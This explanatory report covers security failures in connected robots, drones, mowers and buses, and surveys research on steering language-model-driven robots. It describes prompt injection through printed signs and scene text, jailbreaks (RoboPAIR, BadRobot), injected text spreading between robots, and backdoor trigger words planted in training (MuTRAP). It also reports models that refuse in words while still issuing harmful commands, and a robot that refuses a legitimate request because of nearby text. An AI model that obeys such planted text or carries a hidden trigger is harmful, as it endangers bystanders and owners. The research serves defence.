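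DJI had an earlier login problem, which Check Point Research found in 2018. DJI identified users across its websites and apps with a browser cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores on the visitor's computer. An attacker who obtained the cookie could take over the person's DJI web account, mobile apps and access to FlightHub, the company's tool for managing drone fleets. Vanian (2018), in *Chinese Drone Giant DJI Fixed This Major Security Vulnerability*, reported that an attacker could have taken control of fleets. The damage from one stolen cookie would have depended on whose it was, since a hobbyist's account might give access to one drone and a fleet manager's to dozens. On the Romo broker, any customer's token gave the same access.

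A year before that, Kevin Finisterre, later one of UniPwn's discoverers, found that DJI's developers had left private keys to the company's cloud storage in publicly visible code. According to DroneXL, the keys let him access customers' flight logs and scans of their passports and driving licences without exploiting a flaw in any drone or knowing any customer's password.

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, post and reply to each other. Gal Nagli of the cloud security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) that the site's main database was open to anyone, exposing private messages between agents, 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million authentication tokens.

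The database service that Moltbook used lets a visitor's browser query the database directly, using a key visible in the site's code. The key is meant to be public, and the service relies on rules about which rows of each table a given user may read or change. These rules apply the ownership condition to table rows instead of robots, and Moltbook had not set any.

Each token let its holder post or send messages on Moltbook as one agent, but did not give control of the computer on which the agent ran. The 1.5 million tokens belonged to only about 17,000 people, many of whom had registered agents in bulk.

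Nagli could change posts as well as read them, and this may have been the greater danger. Agents on the site read each other's posts and may act on instructions in them. Without using any tokens, someone could have rewritten a popular post to try to influence thousands of agents, including some with access to their owners' email and files.

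## Experiments on robots directed by language models

Someone who could rewrite posts on Moltbook might have steered the agents that read them. A robot that gets its plans from a language model has the same weakness, and text on a poster can steer it. An attacker can do this without a password, token or network connection by placing text in the camera's view or, if the robot takes spoken orders, by speaking within range of its microphone.

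### Orders and observations in one text

At each step, the robot's software typically gives the model one text containing the manufacturer's standing instructions, the operator's order, the actions available to the robot and a description of what the sensors have detected. The model returns a plan, which ordinary code turns into movement. A vision-language model also accepts camera images, including any writing in them.

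A language model that directs a robot receives the operator's commands and the text on a stranger's poster as the same kind of input, although only the operator is authorized to command the robot. Prompt injection means placing text where a model will treat it as an order. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) attributes it to language models being unable to reliably distinguish data from instructions. A robot that acts on such text is a confused deputy, because it uses its operator's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the text. Its log would therefore show a genuine operator and a valid session.

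Early work mostly concerned jailbreaks, in which the person giving the orders words them so that the model drops its safety rules. RoboPAIR (2024) used one language model to repeatedly rewrite requests to another. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives its success rate as 100% on a self-driving model, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a Unitree Go2. BadRobot (2024) exploited three weaknesses. According to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), one is that a model may refuse in words while still issuing the harmful commands. Both attacks require someone who can already give the robot orders, but later experiments removed that requirement.

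### Signs in front of a drone and a car

In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed signs in the view of three systems. A drone had to pick the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing. DriveLM, a driving system, answered questions about a car's six camera images and then chose an action. CloudTrack searched a drone's video for a vehicle matching a description, here a particular police department's patrol car. The researchers ran each system with GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and with InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open one.

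Another language model proposed short phrases for a sign, then proposed new ones based on which had worked. A search program then varied the phrase and the colours together, favouring combinations that worked across several images. The attacker is assumed to know the target model's standing instructions and to be able to send it test images, but not to see inside it. That is plausible for a robot on general sale, since the bench testers repeatedly copied robots' software.

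The table shows how often the model chose the option the attacker wanted. The first three rows give results for images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Patrol car search | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
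| Small real vehicle, sign nearby | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

GPT-4o almost never made the attacker's choice when there was no sign, so the attack caused nearly all the cases in which it did. InternVL often made that choice by mistake even with no sign. In the driving test, the sign's presence raised InternVL's rate from 33% to 51%, but the margins of error overlap, so the sign may have had little effect. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text in images better.

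For the real vehicle, the researchers printed the signs and parked a second small vehicle in its path, so the right decision was to stop. They varied the lighting and the positions. The rates count the model's decisions on photographs from the vehicle's camera, not collisions. In one example, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still directed the vehicle to go because the sign suggested it was safe. The best evidence about complete behaviour comes from a flight simulator, where the drone always landed on the safer roof without a sign but chose the dangerous one in 92% of runs with the sign.

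A hastily written sign often fails. GPT-4o ignored two signs that told the car to go while pedestrians were crossing, then obeyed one of them after the researchers changed its colours. In the landing test on GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase worked 6% of the time even in the best colours. Well-chosen phrases worked 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% in the best colours. Signs designed for one exact camera view worked 84% of the time on that view but only 48% on new ones. Someone who has spent time testing signs on the same model is therefore a much bigger threat than someone who writes one as a prank. Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on the driving system, so some bystanders might not notice the attack.

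Two of these signs were statements rather than orders. One described a roof as safe and the other labelled a civilian car as a police car. A model that separated orders from data perfectly could still be misled by them. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* treats false descriptions of the surroundings as a distinct problem for robots, because such descriptions have to agree with physical objects. Unlike an agent that only reads web pages, a robot can check the sign against the roof itself, but GPT-4o usually relied on the sign even though it had an image of the roof.

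### Writing on a household wall

A sign can also lead a robot to plan something harmful when nobody has given it an order. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, using AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. They generated 3,957 harmful tasks across 544 scenes, most of which involved injuring people or animals or destroying objects. Their software wrote a short text for each task and pasted it onto the simulated camera image, for example on a wall or table. GPT-4o then judged whether the resulting plan was harmful. In a separate test, they used pasted text to stop the robot from planning ordinary tasks, such as turning on a lamp.

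| Model | Ordinary tasks planned correctly | Same, with disruptive text | Harmful tasks planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 60% | 14% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 13% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 25% | 12% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 12% | 10% | 32% |
| GLM-4.5 | 23% | 17% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 | 22% | 14% | 21% |

The drop for GPT-4o is about three quarters, although the study prints it as 57%, which does not match its own figures.

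Claude 3.5, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-VL2 planned fewer than a quarter of ordinary tasks correctly (first column), so they may have failed at the harmful ones because they plan poorly. Li and colleagues suspect this of GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-VL2. Claude 3.5's rate in the last column, the lowest, may therefore not mean that it is the most resistant to attack. Qwen3-VL's high rate may be partly due to the researchers refining their texts against a Qwen model before trying them on the others.

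In the study, the model complied with 29% of harmful requests given directly as orders and 57% of the same requests pasted unchanged into the scene. This suggests that how well the model's training to refuse harmful requests works depends partly on where the request appears. The location within the room hardly mattered, with rates of 74% to 75% on the wall, floor, table and camera lens.

The pasted text was flat and clean, whereas real paper curls and catches glare. A text-recognition program could read 91% of the pasted text. No robot moved in this study either, so the rates apply only to plans.

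### When the operator and the sign disagree

In both studies, the sign had little to conflict with, because the CHAI systems asked the model an open question, such as which roof was safe, and the household robot had no order at all in the harmful-task test. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, gave seven models an explicit order from a user and put conflicting text in the picture. Some of the text was misleading, and some was a warning that the model should follow. They used 250 image-editing cases and 100 cases of handling household objects.

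Most of the models could read over 80% of the text when asked to, but often ignored it when planning. Without added defence, GPT-4o followed 8% of misleading texts and 65% of helpful ones. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts and only 4% of the helpful ones. Most of the study's numbers come from image editing, and the models were more vulnerable when handling objects, so GPT-4o's 8% is probably too low for a robot.

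Still, 8% is far below the 71% to 93% success rates of the CHAI signs against GPT-4o. Part of the gap comes from the signs, since Chang and colleagues began with plain white text in a corner of the image. But their most effective wording for misleading texts reached only 29% on GPT-4o. The explicit order probably explains much of the remaining gap. If so, a robot in the middle of a specific job is harder to redirect than one whose model is choosing what to do next.

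GPT-5's result also shows that a low attack rate doesn't necessarily mean a robot handles signs well. A robot that ignores every sign cannot be misled by a false one, but it will also drive past a genuine road closure. Chang and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of error, following text that should be ignored and ignoring text that should be followed. In edited street scenes, a driving model turned right because of a billboard and drove on despite a road closure sign. A real robot arm running on GPT-4o moved a toy despite a handwritten note not to touch it because the paint was wet. It also refused a legitimate request because of some words in a nearby artwork. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often either error occurs.

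Requiring proof of identity from anyone who gives an instruction runs into the same difficulty. Burbano and colleagues accept that it could work in a household, where the robot can know everyone entitled to command it. But a car on a public road has to respond to a stranger holding up a sign to direct traffic.

### One robot's input, another robot's actions

Some systems use a single model to plan for several robots, which gives injected text more ways to spread. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) ran 252 trials on LLaMAR, a research system of this kind, using GPT-4o-mini in one simulated kitchen. In the main task, the robots had to put food in a fridge. The injected text was meant to make them break a mug and an egg, or carry out a four-step sequence that ended with a knife in a closed microwave.

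The researchers added the text directly to the list of things a robot had observed, so the robot did not have to read it through a camera. The reported success rates are therefore upper bounds for a real sign. Three persuasive wordings led a single robot to complete an average of 63% of the two-step goal but only 15% of the four-step one. The model seems to have had trouble sustaining a long plan that appeared only among its observations. When the researchers put the text in the task instruction, which the planning module also reads, the same wordings led the robot to complete 45% of the four-step goal.

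These robots often abandoned an explicit order, which seems at odds with Chang and colleagues' result. The most likely reasons for the difference are that the model received the text directly rather than as part of an image, and that GPT-4o-mini is a small model. Disguising the text also made it more effective, as text presented as a kitchen safety notice achieved 70% of the two-step goal, compared with 20% for a bare command among the observations.

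In tests with two robots, the researchers gave the safety notice to only one of them. When the robot listed first in the model's input received it, the other robot broke something in all five runs. When the robot listed second received it, the first robot never broke anything. In a team of three, text given to the first robot affected each of the others in three of five runs, while text given to the last robot affected neither of the others.

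Nagaraja and colleagues explain this by saying that the model chose the first robot's action before it reached the second robot's text. I doubt that, because a language model reads its entire input before writing any of its answer. Their counts suggest a simpler explanation, that the model tends to give the extra job to a robot further down the list. Even when both robots received the text, the second attempted the harmful actions three times as often as the first.

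Whichever explanation is right, an investigator who examines the inputs of the robot that breaks the egg may find nothing unusual. In 13 of the 30 multi-robot runs with injected text, the team also finished its assigned job, so a supervisor who checked only the fridge would have seen nothing wrong.

Giving each robot its own request to the model stopped the spread in all five runs, though the robot that received the text still obeyed it. A more carefully written text reached a second robot in one of five runs, through a memory that the robots shared. The second robot acted on it only after it had finished its own task and had nothing else to do.

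All of these samples are small. Five successes out of five are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as low as 55%, and five failures with a rate as high as 45%. The researchers saw the effect of this when they repeated the two-robot test and the number of runs with spread fell from five in five to three. The difference between the first and second robots is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a split of five to nothing less than 1% of the time.

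### Trigger words planted in training

Injected text works even on an honestly trained model. Someone who takes part in the training can also teach the model to respond to a signal that only they know.

Robot makers often start with a general language model and adapt it to a kitchen or a warehouse. One way to do this with little computation is to train a soft prompt, a small set of numbers that the software places in front of every instruction, while the model stays unchanged. In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University in New York State considered an attacker who supplies the training examples or carries out the training. The researchers added a trigger word to the instruction in a tenth of the examples and replaced the correct plan with a harmful one. The trained soft prompt led the model to produce good plans normally and the harmful plan when the trigger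 appeared.

The experiment covered seven open models and used two triggers for each. The trigger produced every step of the harmful plan in 97% to 100% of cases. Without it, the models behaved safely in over 99% of cases.

Testing the robot on its normal work probably wouldn't expose the tampering. Al Nahian and colleagues tested five of the models on six simulated household tasks, and all five had a slightly higher average success rate after the attack, for example 71% instead of 69% for Llama 2. Llama 2's results on individual tasks changed more, falling from 97% to 62% on one and rising from 5% to 51% on another. But a buyer could spot these changes only by comparing the model with an untampered version, which the buyer wouldn't normally have.

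The researchers also planted up to 20 triggers at once. Defenders who scan for backdoors often look for one unusually strong link between a word and an output, and many triggers make that link harder to find. With 20 triggers chosen by earlier methods, ordinary words set off the harmful plan 40% of the time. The new method chooses triggers by optimisation, which reduced this rate to 1.6%, while even the weakest trigger still worked 98% of the time.

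Finally, the team put a tampered planner on a real robot arm with a wheeled base and tested it with a toy knife and a toy hand. When the order contained the trigger, the robot planned to cut the hand instead of serving an apple. Patel's *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (2026) rightly stresses that the team had deliberately compromised the model, and that adding the same letters to an order for an ordinary robot would do nothing.

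The attacker therefore has to succeed first in training and later in getting the trigger into an order. The second step may be easy. Van Wonderen's *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (2026) describes a version of the demonstration in which the robot received its order by voice. If a robot accepts orders from any voice, a visitor can say the trigger word.

The first step is harder to judge. The largest models in the experiment had about 8 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Commercial services generally accept text and images but not a customer's raw soft prompt, so the attack as built suits open models that a robot maker or its contractor runs. Patel quotes Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, as saying that the scenario is practical because many robotics companies don't train their own models and may rely on a third party with the expertise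 or the computers. The proofs discussed earlier show that a buyer may be unable to detect some backdoors even in principle. In *PROTEA* (2026), the Binghamton group turned to checking each plan before the robot acts.

### From test models to products

A model's harmful plan leads to harmful movement only if the software between the model and the motors allows it. In the kitchen simulator, almost every harmful action the model attempted went ahead. But the simulator represents real robots poorly, since it would let a robot slice an egg it had already smashed. On a commercial robot, speed limits or a fixed list of permitted actions might block more harmful actions, and others might fail because the gripper misses the object.

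The experiments with signs and injected text used models from 2024 and 2025, several of them small. Results for chatbots suggest that newer models resist jailbreaks much better than older ones. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that attacks that adapt to the model's replies succeeded more than 90% of the time against older models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. Against the most robust models it tested, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average success rate across all attack methods was about 17%.

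The improvement does not continue with every release. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three newer Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. On the two kinds of attack that all three faced, the success rate was 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, the newest.

These rates are far below the ones in the robot experiments, but they measure the success of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model do something it should refuse to do for anyone. Someone who wants to take over a robot can often give it a harmless order, such as walking to the front door, that it should refuse only because that person isn't authorised to give it. Training a model to recognise dangerous requests doesn't teach it to check who is giving the order.

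*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (October 2026) reports that the refusals language models give in conversation do not carry over when the models control a robot. This fits the older BadRobot finding that models can refuse in words and act anyway.

Reading text in images more accurately could make a model easier or harder to mislead. GPT-4o's skill at reading signs seems to have made it easier to mislead than InternVL, whereas GPT-5 read the text in its images and mostly disregarded it. A more conclusive test than any of these would put optimised signs in front of a current model on a real robot, with an explicit order from its operator, and count both the false signs it obeyed and the genuine warnings it ignored.

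## Remote access kept by manufacturers

A robot's manufacturer can install remote access before the sale, so it does not have to deceive the robot's planner as a stranger with a printed sign would. The manufacturer becomes a third party when it uses that access without the owner's consent, even if its staff only want to fix a fault.

### The tunnel in the Go1

Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained a program that opened a remote-access tunnel once the robot found an internet connection, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. The program was part of CloudSail, a commercial service for reaching equipment behind routers. Home routers normally block connections that begin outside the network, but they let this traffic through because the robot started the connection from inside. Anyone with a valid key to Unitree's CloudSail account could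 reach the robot and then try to reach other devices on the same network. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) records that the robot's documentation did not mention the tunnel and that Unitree gave owners no choice about it.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who published UniPwn later that year, found the tunnel in their own Go1s and confirmed it on each other's. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that the web interface showed the robots' locations and live camera views without a login. Full control also required the password to the robot's onboard computer, which was the same on every Go1 unless the owner had changed it. Changing it was not straightforward because some of the robot's scripts relied on the original.

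Unitree replied that hackers had "illegally obtained the management key" of the tunnel service and used it to change data and programs on customers' machines. The company said that it had shut the service down, that newer models were unaffected, and that such tunnels were common in robots. The reply did not explain why Unitree had not told owners about the tunnel. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the tunnel intentional. A tunnel for support and a tunnel for spying would look the same from inside the robot, and Makris told Axios he could not tell whether Unitree had planned a surveillance backdoor or had built the system carelessly.

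Unitree cancelled the key within two days of the researchers' publication in March 2025, more than a year after it first received a report on Twitter of a suspected backdoor. The tunnel program stayed on the robots, so a new key would allow remote access again. INCIBE rates the flaw's severity as medium (6.6), partly on the assumption that an attacker needs privileges that are hard to get. The score therefore reflects the danger from outsiders but not from the manufacturer, which had the key from the start.

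### What the G1 reports

A manufacturer can also use its connection to collect data. In their 2025 audit of Unitree's G1 humanoid, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues captured ten minutes of the robot's messages just before it encrypted them. Every 300 seconds, the G1 sent outside servers a report of about 4.5 kilobytes containing its battery voltages and temperatures, the torque and temperature of every joint, its tilt, and a list of the services it was running.

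A repair department would want exactly this information, although the audit describes the robot as a trojan horse for surveillance. The researchers also found software on the G1 that could stream sound and video, but said they had not confirmed that any such stream left the robot. Two of their measurements are hard to reconcile. A 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits per second, but they measured about a million bits per second on the same connection, more than 8,000 times as much. The higher figure may be a brief peak or a mistake, or they may not have decoded most of the traffic.

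The researchers' complaint about consent is stronger. The robot sent the reports without notifying its operator, which they argue breaches European data protection rules requiring a legal basis and notice to the people concerned. Joint temperatures from a laboratory robot reveal little about anyone, but the same readings from a household robot would show when somebody was at home. The connection also coordinated software updates, so it could affect what the robot did.

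The audit recommends CAI, a tool from the first author's company, as a defence, which is a reason to be careful with the audit's more dramatic language. The researchers told Unitree about their findings before publication, but the audit includes no reply. They judged the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

### Yarbo's mowers

Yarbo sells a yard robot on tank treads that costs about $5,000, weighs about 200 pounds (90 kilograms), and can push mower blades or a snowblower. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes how Makris, working from Germany, tracked more than 11,000 of these machines and took control of one while it was mowing a field in upstate New York. Hollister then lay down in front of another in California, with its owner's permission. The robot, driving in reverse with its blades off, climbed onto his chest before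 Makris backed it away.

Hollister also checked the data Makris had collected. He drove to addresses that the robots had disclosed and found Yarbo machines and their owners there. One owner, Wayne Yu, confirmed that the Wi-Fi passwords were his. But Hollister did not describe testing Makris's claim that a remote command could release the robot after somebody had pressed the red emergency stop button. If Makris is right, the button only sends the computer a request, which another request can cancel. A stop that physically cut the power would not have this weakness.

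One of the two ways into the fleet was a remote-access tunnel to every robot, combined with a root password that was the same on all of them. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) notes that owners had no setting to turn the tunnel off and that a factory reset did not remove it. If an owner changed the password, the next update restored the old one.

The other route to the mowers was the message broker. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, credits Markus Lassfolk of the security firm Truesec with reporting that the phone app contained one broker credential for all users. The broker also did not check who owned which robot, so even without the shared credential, any customer could have commanded any mower, as on DJI's broker before it was repaired. CISA knew of no attacks using these flaws.

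Yarbo at first defended the tunnel. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* quotes the company's explanation that it was deliberate and meant to provide "timely and accurate solutions to mechanical or software concerns". Yarbo also assured Makris that his robot was secure and under his exclusive control. Security researchers generally give a company time for repairs before they publish, but Makris did not. He had found no security contact at Yarbo, and customer support had tried to explain the access away.

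Yarbo (2026) accepted the core findings as accurate one day after their publication. Kenneth Kohlmann, a co-founder, apologised for the flaws and for the company's first response.

| Makris's and Lassfolk's findings | Yarbo's explanation | Changes Yarbo announced |
|---|---|---|
| A remote tunnel that owners could not turn off | Staff used it to diagnose faults | Revoked the old credentials; promised a new tunnel only for owners who ask for it |
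| One root password for every robot | An old design choice | A different password for each robot |
| Deleted files that reappeared | Protection against accidental damage | A review of which files need protection |
| One broker credential and no ownership check | An old design choice | A certificate for each robot and a check that users own the robots they command |

The promise about the tunnel changed within days. Yarbo initially planned to keep the tunnel for authorised staff, who would need the user's permission. Its spokespeople argued that removing it completely would delay help with safety and connection problems when nobody could inspect the machine in person. *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* (Hollister, 2026) reports that Kohlmann had gone further by the following Monday, saying that a dormant setup script might stay on each robot and would install "a temporary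 one-time tunnel" if the owner triggered it.

Outsiders will find that promise hard to check because Yarbo is not giving owners the new root passwords, which keep intruders out but also stop owners from inspecting their robots for a tunnel. Hollister suggests that Makris, now in touch with the company, might be able to verify the changes. In its first progress report, Yarbo (2026) announced that it had retired the shared root password and destroyed the old tunnel credentials. In a second report, Yarbo added that the broker now checks ownership and declared the key improvements complete, but did not mention the opt-in tunnel.

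### Machines that stop working

Yarbo's staff may never have used their access against a customer. In two other disputes, machines stopped working after their owners did something the manufacturer may not have wanted.

In 2025 the engineer Harishankar Narayanan published an account of his iLife A11 robot vacuum. He noticed that it continually sent data to the manufacturer's servers, so he blocked the address that received its logs but still allowed software updates. A few days later, the vacuum would not start. The service centre told him it worked perfectly and sent it back, but it failed again after a few days at his home. This happened repeatedly until the warranty ran out. Narayanan then took the vacuum apart and found a record of a remote command that had changed its startup instructions at the time it first failed. He reversed the change, and the vacuum worked again.

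This is one owner's reading of the logs on one machine. The logs could not show whether an employee had disabled the vacuum deliberately or a server had shut it down automatically because it had stopped reporting. An automatic shutdown would be less sinister but would probably affect more owners. Narayanan later ran the vacuum without the company's servers, so it did not need them to clean a floor.

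A manufacturer can disable a machine without a live connection if the machine's firmware already contains the instructions. In 2022 several Impuls trains built by the Polish company Newag would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them, though their computers showed no fault. SPS hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector. At the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2023, the researchers described code that locked a train after it had stood for days at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. Replacing certain parts could also trigger a lock, and an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab released a lock.

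Newag denied putting deliberate failures into its software, and its president suggested that a competitor might have interfered with it. A lock tied to rival workshops could hardly be an accident, so the dispute is over who wrote the code. The researchers reported finding locks in several operators' trains, which is easier to explain if the code came from the factory.

Newag sued SPS and the three researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. In a second congress talk, in December 2024, the researchers described the 140-page claim, which was still before the courts. They said that one operator had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a train, a job that took ten minutes. Whatever the courts decide, the case shows how much a machine's owner depends on outsiders who are willing to take its software apart and able to bear the consequences.

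### A bus inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. It took them into tunnels that blocked external signals. Fortune (2025) describes the tunnels as underground mines. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that neither bus connected its cameras to the internet. Only the Yutong could receive software updates over the air, and its mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, reached the controls for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but reported no sign that the company had tried.

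Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that its communications unit had no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that it installed updates only with the operator's approval. This only partly conflicts with Ruter's account. Ruter did not claim that anyone could drive the bus remotely, and Yutong's list of isolated systems does not include the battery. A bus with isolated steering can still stop if it loses power. The two accounts conflict more directly over what an update can change, because Yutong says its updates affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

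Later inquiries have not settled this. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore institute, reports that a British investigation agreed with Ruter in January that remote disabling was possible. However, in routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025), Yutong and its British dealer say that updates in Britain require a visit to the vehicle. The government likewise told a parliamentary committee in a June 2026 letter, summarised in Beyond the Vote (2026), that workshops install the updates on England's roughly 600 Yutong buses. Updating buses in a workshop removes one means of remote access, but does not remove any mobile connection that a bus uses for diagnostics.

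In Denmark, the consultancy EY found no documented reason to consider Chinese buses a greater cybersecurity risk than others. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) notes that EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. Ruter's test is better evidence of what a manufacturer can do to a Yutong bus. It is weak evidence on whether other manufacturers have less control over theirs, because the comparison bus was three years older and from a generation without remote updates. Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* (2025) reports that Movia, the Danish operator that commissioned the EY review, had already pointed out that any electric bus with online software could in principle be deactivated.

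Ruter found that the Yutong's critical systems had only one external link, which makes them fairly easy to isolate. Ruter is building a firewall and a mechanism that delays incoming signals, so that its staff can examine updates before the bus receives them. It expects isolating these systems to become harder as manufacturers connect more of a bus's systems to each other.

Some Finnish operators have disconnected their Yutong buses. In MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* ("Finland has bought many electric buses from China that have a 'kill switch'"), Johanna Wallin of the Helsinki transport authority says that these operators lose remote diagnosis and that disconnecting the buses may affect repairs under warranty.

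### What the access is for

Manufacturers need remote access to quickly repair faults in connected machines they have already sold. Yarbo, for example, used remote updates to retire its dangerous shared root password. Remote diagnosis also saves the owner of a 200-pound mower from shipping it. Another reason to keep access is theft. OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* describes General Motors' OnStar service, which can prevent a stolen car from restarting or slow it to idling speed while the steering and brakes keep working.

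Recalls are the hardest case for a rule that manufacturers may not act without the owner's consent. In 2016 Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note7 phones because their batteries could catch fire, but some owners kept theirs. Samsung then prepared an update that would stop the remaining American phones from charging. The carrier Verizon at first refused to distribute it, because customers without another phone might be unable to call for help. Both companies had safety reasons, and a robot with a dangerous battery could create the same dilemma, particularly if a disabled person relied on it.

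The main objection is that a machine gives access to anyone who has the right credential, whatever their intentions, as happened with the Go1. One company key can also expose a whole fleet, like the shared key in the 7,000-robot calculation. Owners usually cannot see whether anyone is using the access. A technician, a thief with a technician's password and a government that has compelled the company to cooperate would all use the same channel.

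The disagreement narrows once each benefit is matched with the access it needs.

| Purpose | Access needed | Can the owner control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | The robot downloads a file and checks the manufacturer's signature | Yes, by approving or postponing the update |
| Repair | A technician connects for one session | Yes, by starting and ending the session |
| Theft recovery | Someone locates or immobilises the machine | Yes, if the owner gives the order from a phone or another device |
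| Urgent recall | The manufacturer restricts a dangerous function | Not always, because some owners will ignore a warning |

None of these purposes requires a permanent connection with root access. Even an urgent recall needs only a narrow power, such as limiting how far a battery can charge. A permanent tunnel lets the company's staff investigate a fault without waiting for the owner to reply. This helps a customer with a broken mower, but only a little, since someone who has asked for help will usually agree to a connection.

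### Access that a law might encourage

Governments may also want access to robots. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse, which critics call Chat Control. The original text would have let authorities order messaging and hosting services to scan their users' content, including encrypted messages. By the end of 2025, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had dropped the scanning orders from its version but still required companies to assess and reduce the risk of abuse. Negotiations were still under way in February 2026.

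In *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, Akalin and Giaretta (2026) argue that such rules could apply to robots. The proposal covers services that let people exchange information directly and interactively over a network, unless this is only a minor feature of another service. AV1, a small robot that sits in a classroom and lets a sick child take part from home, seems to fit that description. A care robot that stores a patient's video messages in the cloud might count as a hosting service.

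They argue that a company can never reduce the risk of abuse to zero, so its duty to deal with the remaining risk never ends. The company therefore has an incentive to scan for illegal items. A scanner has to examine everything to find the few that exist, and on a robot this could include sound, video and records of behaviour. The scanning system then becomes a target, because designers cannot build access that only legitimate users will ever use. A legal duty would also give manufacturers a respectable reason to keep access they wanted anyway.

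The weakest step in the argument is from reading a robot's data to controlling the robot. A scanner that copies video does not by itself let anyone move the robot, and an intruder would need a further flaw or a badly designed system to do that. The legal argument is also uncertain, as the authors acknowledge that the proposal never mentions robots and that their scenarios are not predictions. A court might well decide that conversation is a minor feature of a robot that mostly lifts patients. But the legal argument is strong for AV1, since communication is its whole purpose. The security argument applies whether the remote access exists because of a law or for a company's own support department.

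### Access the owner switches on

A manufacturer can keep most of the benefits of remote access with a support channel that is closed by default. The owner opens it in the app or, more safely, by pressing a button on the robot, which an intruder on the internet cannot do. The robot then gives one named technician a credential that expires after an hour and works only on that robot. The technician might be allowed to read fault records but need separate approval to drive the motors. A light on the robot shows when the channel is open, and the owner can close it at any time.

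Yarbo's plan includes some of this. The company promised to record who connected, when, why and under which work order, and to show owners a history of access. Such a log is useful only if the people whose access it records cannot edit it, so neither the manufacturer's servers nor the robot should hold the only copy. The robot could send each entry to the owner's phone as the session opens, so that a later deletion would not remove the owner's copy.

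Even with the support channel closed, a manufacturer could quietly install a new tunnel through a software update. Ruter's answer is to hold updates back and inspect them, which is realistic for a transport operator but not for a household. A household can benefit from other people's inspections if every owner receives the same software. The manufacturer could publish a fingerprint of each update, a short code computed from the file, in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and the robot could reject any update not listed there. Google publishes such a log for the system software on its Pixel phones.

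A company that wanted to plant a tunnel in one customer's robot would have to list the altered file in the public log, where researchers could ask why it existed. If it put the tunnel in everyone's update instead, any researcher who bought a robot would have a copy to examine. The log would not show that an update was harmless, so this works only if researchers can read the software. A manufacturer that encrypts its updates would have to let independent examiners decrypt them.

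## Recorded attacks and counts of known flaws

Researchers carried out most of the takeovers described so far, on machines they owned or had permission to use. Other people have taken over machines without permission, and some of the best-documented cases are older than the cloud services that household robots depend on.

### Machines that obeyed a stranger's signal

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, stopped when they should have run, and their alarms failed to reach the central computer. The council had recently bought a radio-controlled system for its pumping stations, so engineers at first suspected faults in the installation. Abrams and Weiss (2008), in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, describe how the problems were traced to Vitek Boden, who had worked on the system for the contractor that installed it and had then failed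 to get a job with the council. Using a laptop, a radio and one of the contractor's control computers, he sent commands that appeared to come from a pumping station. The equipment accepted them because the system checked only the station number in each message.

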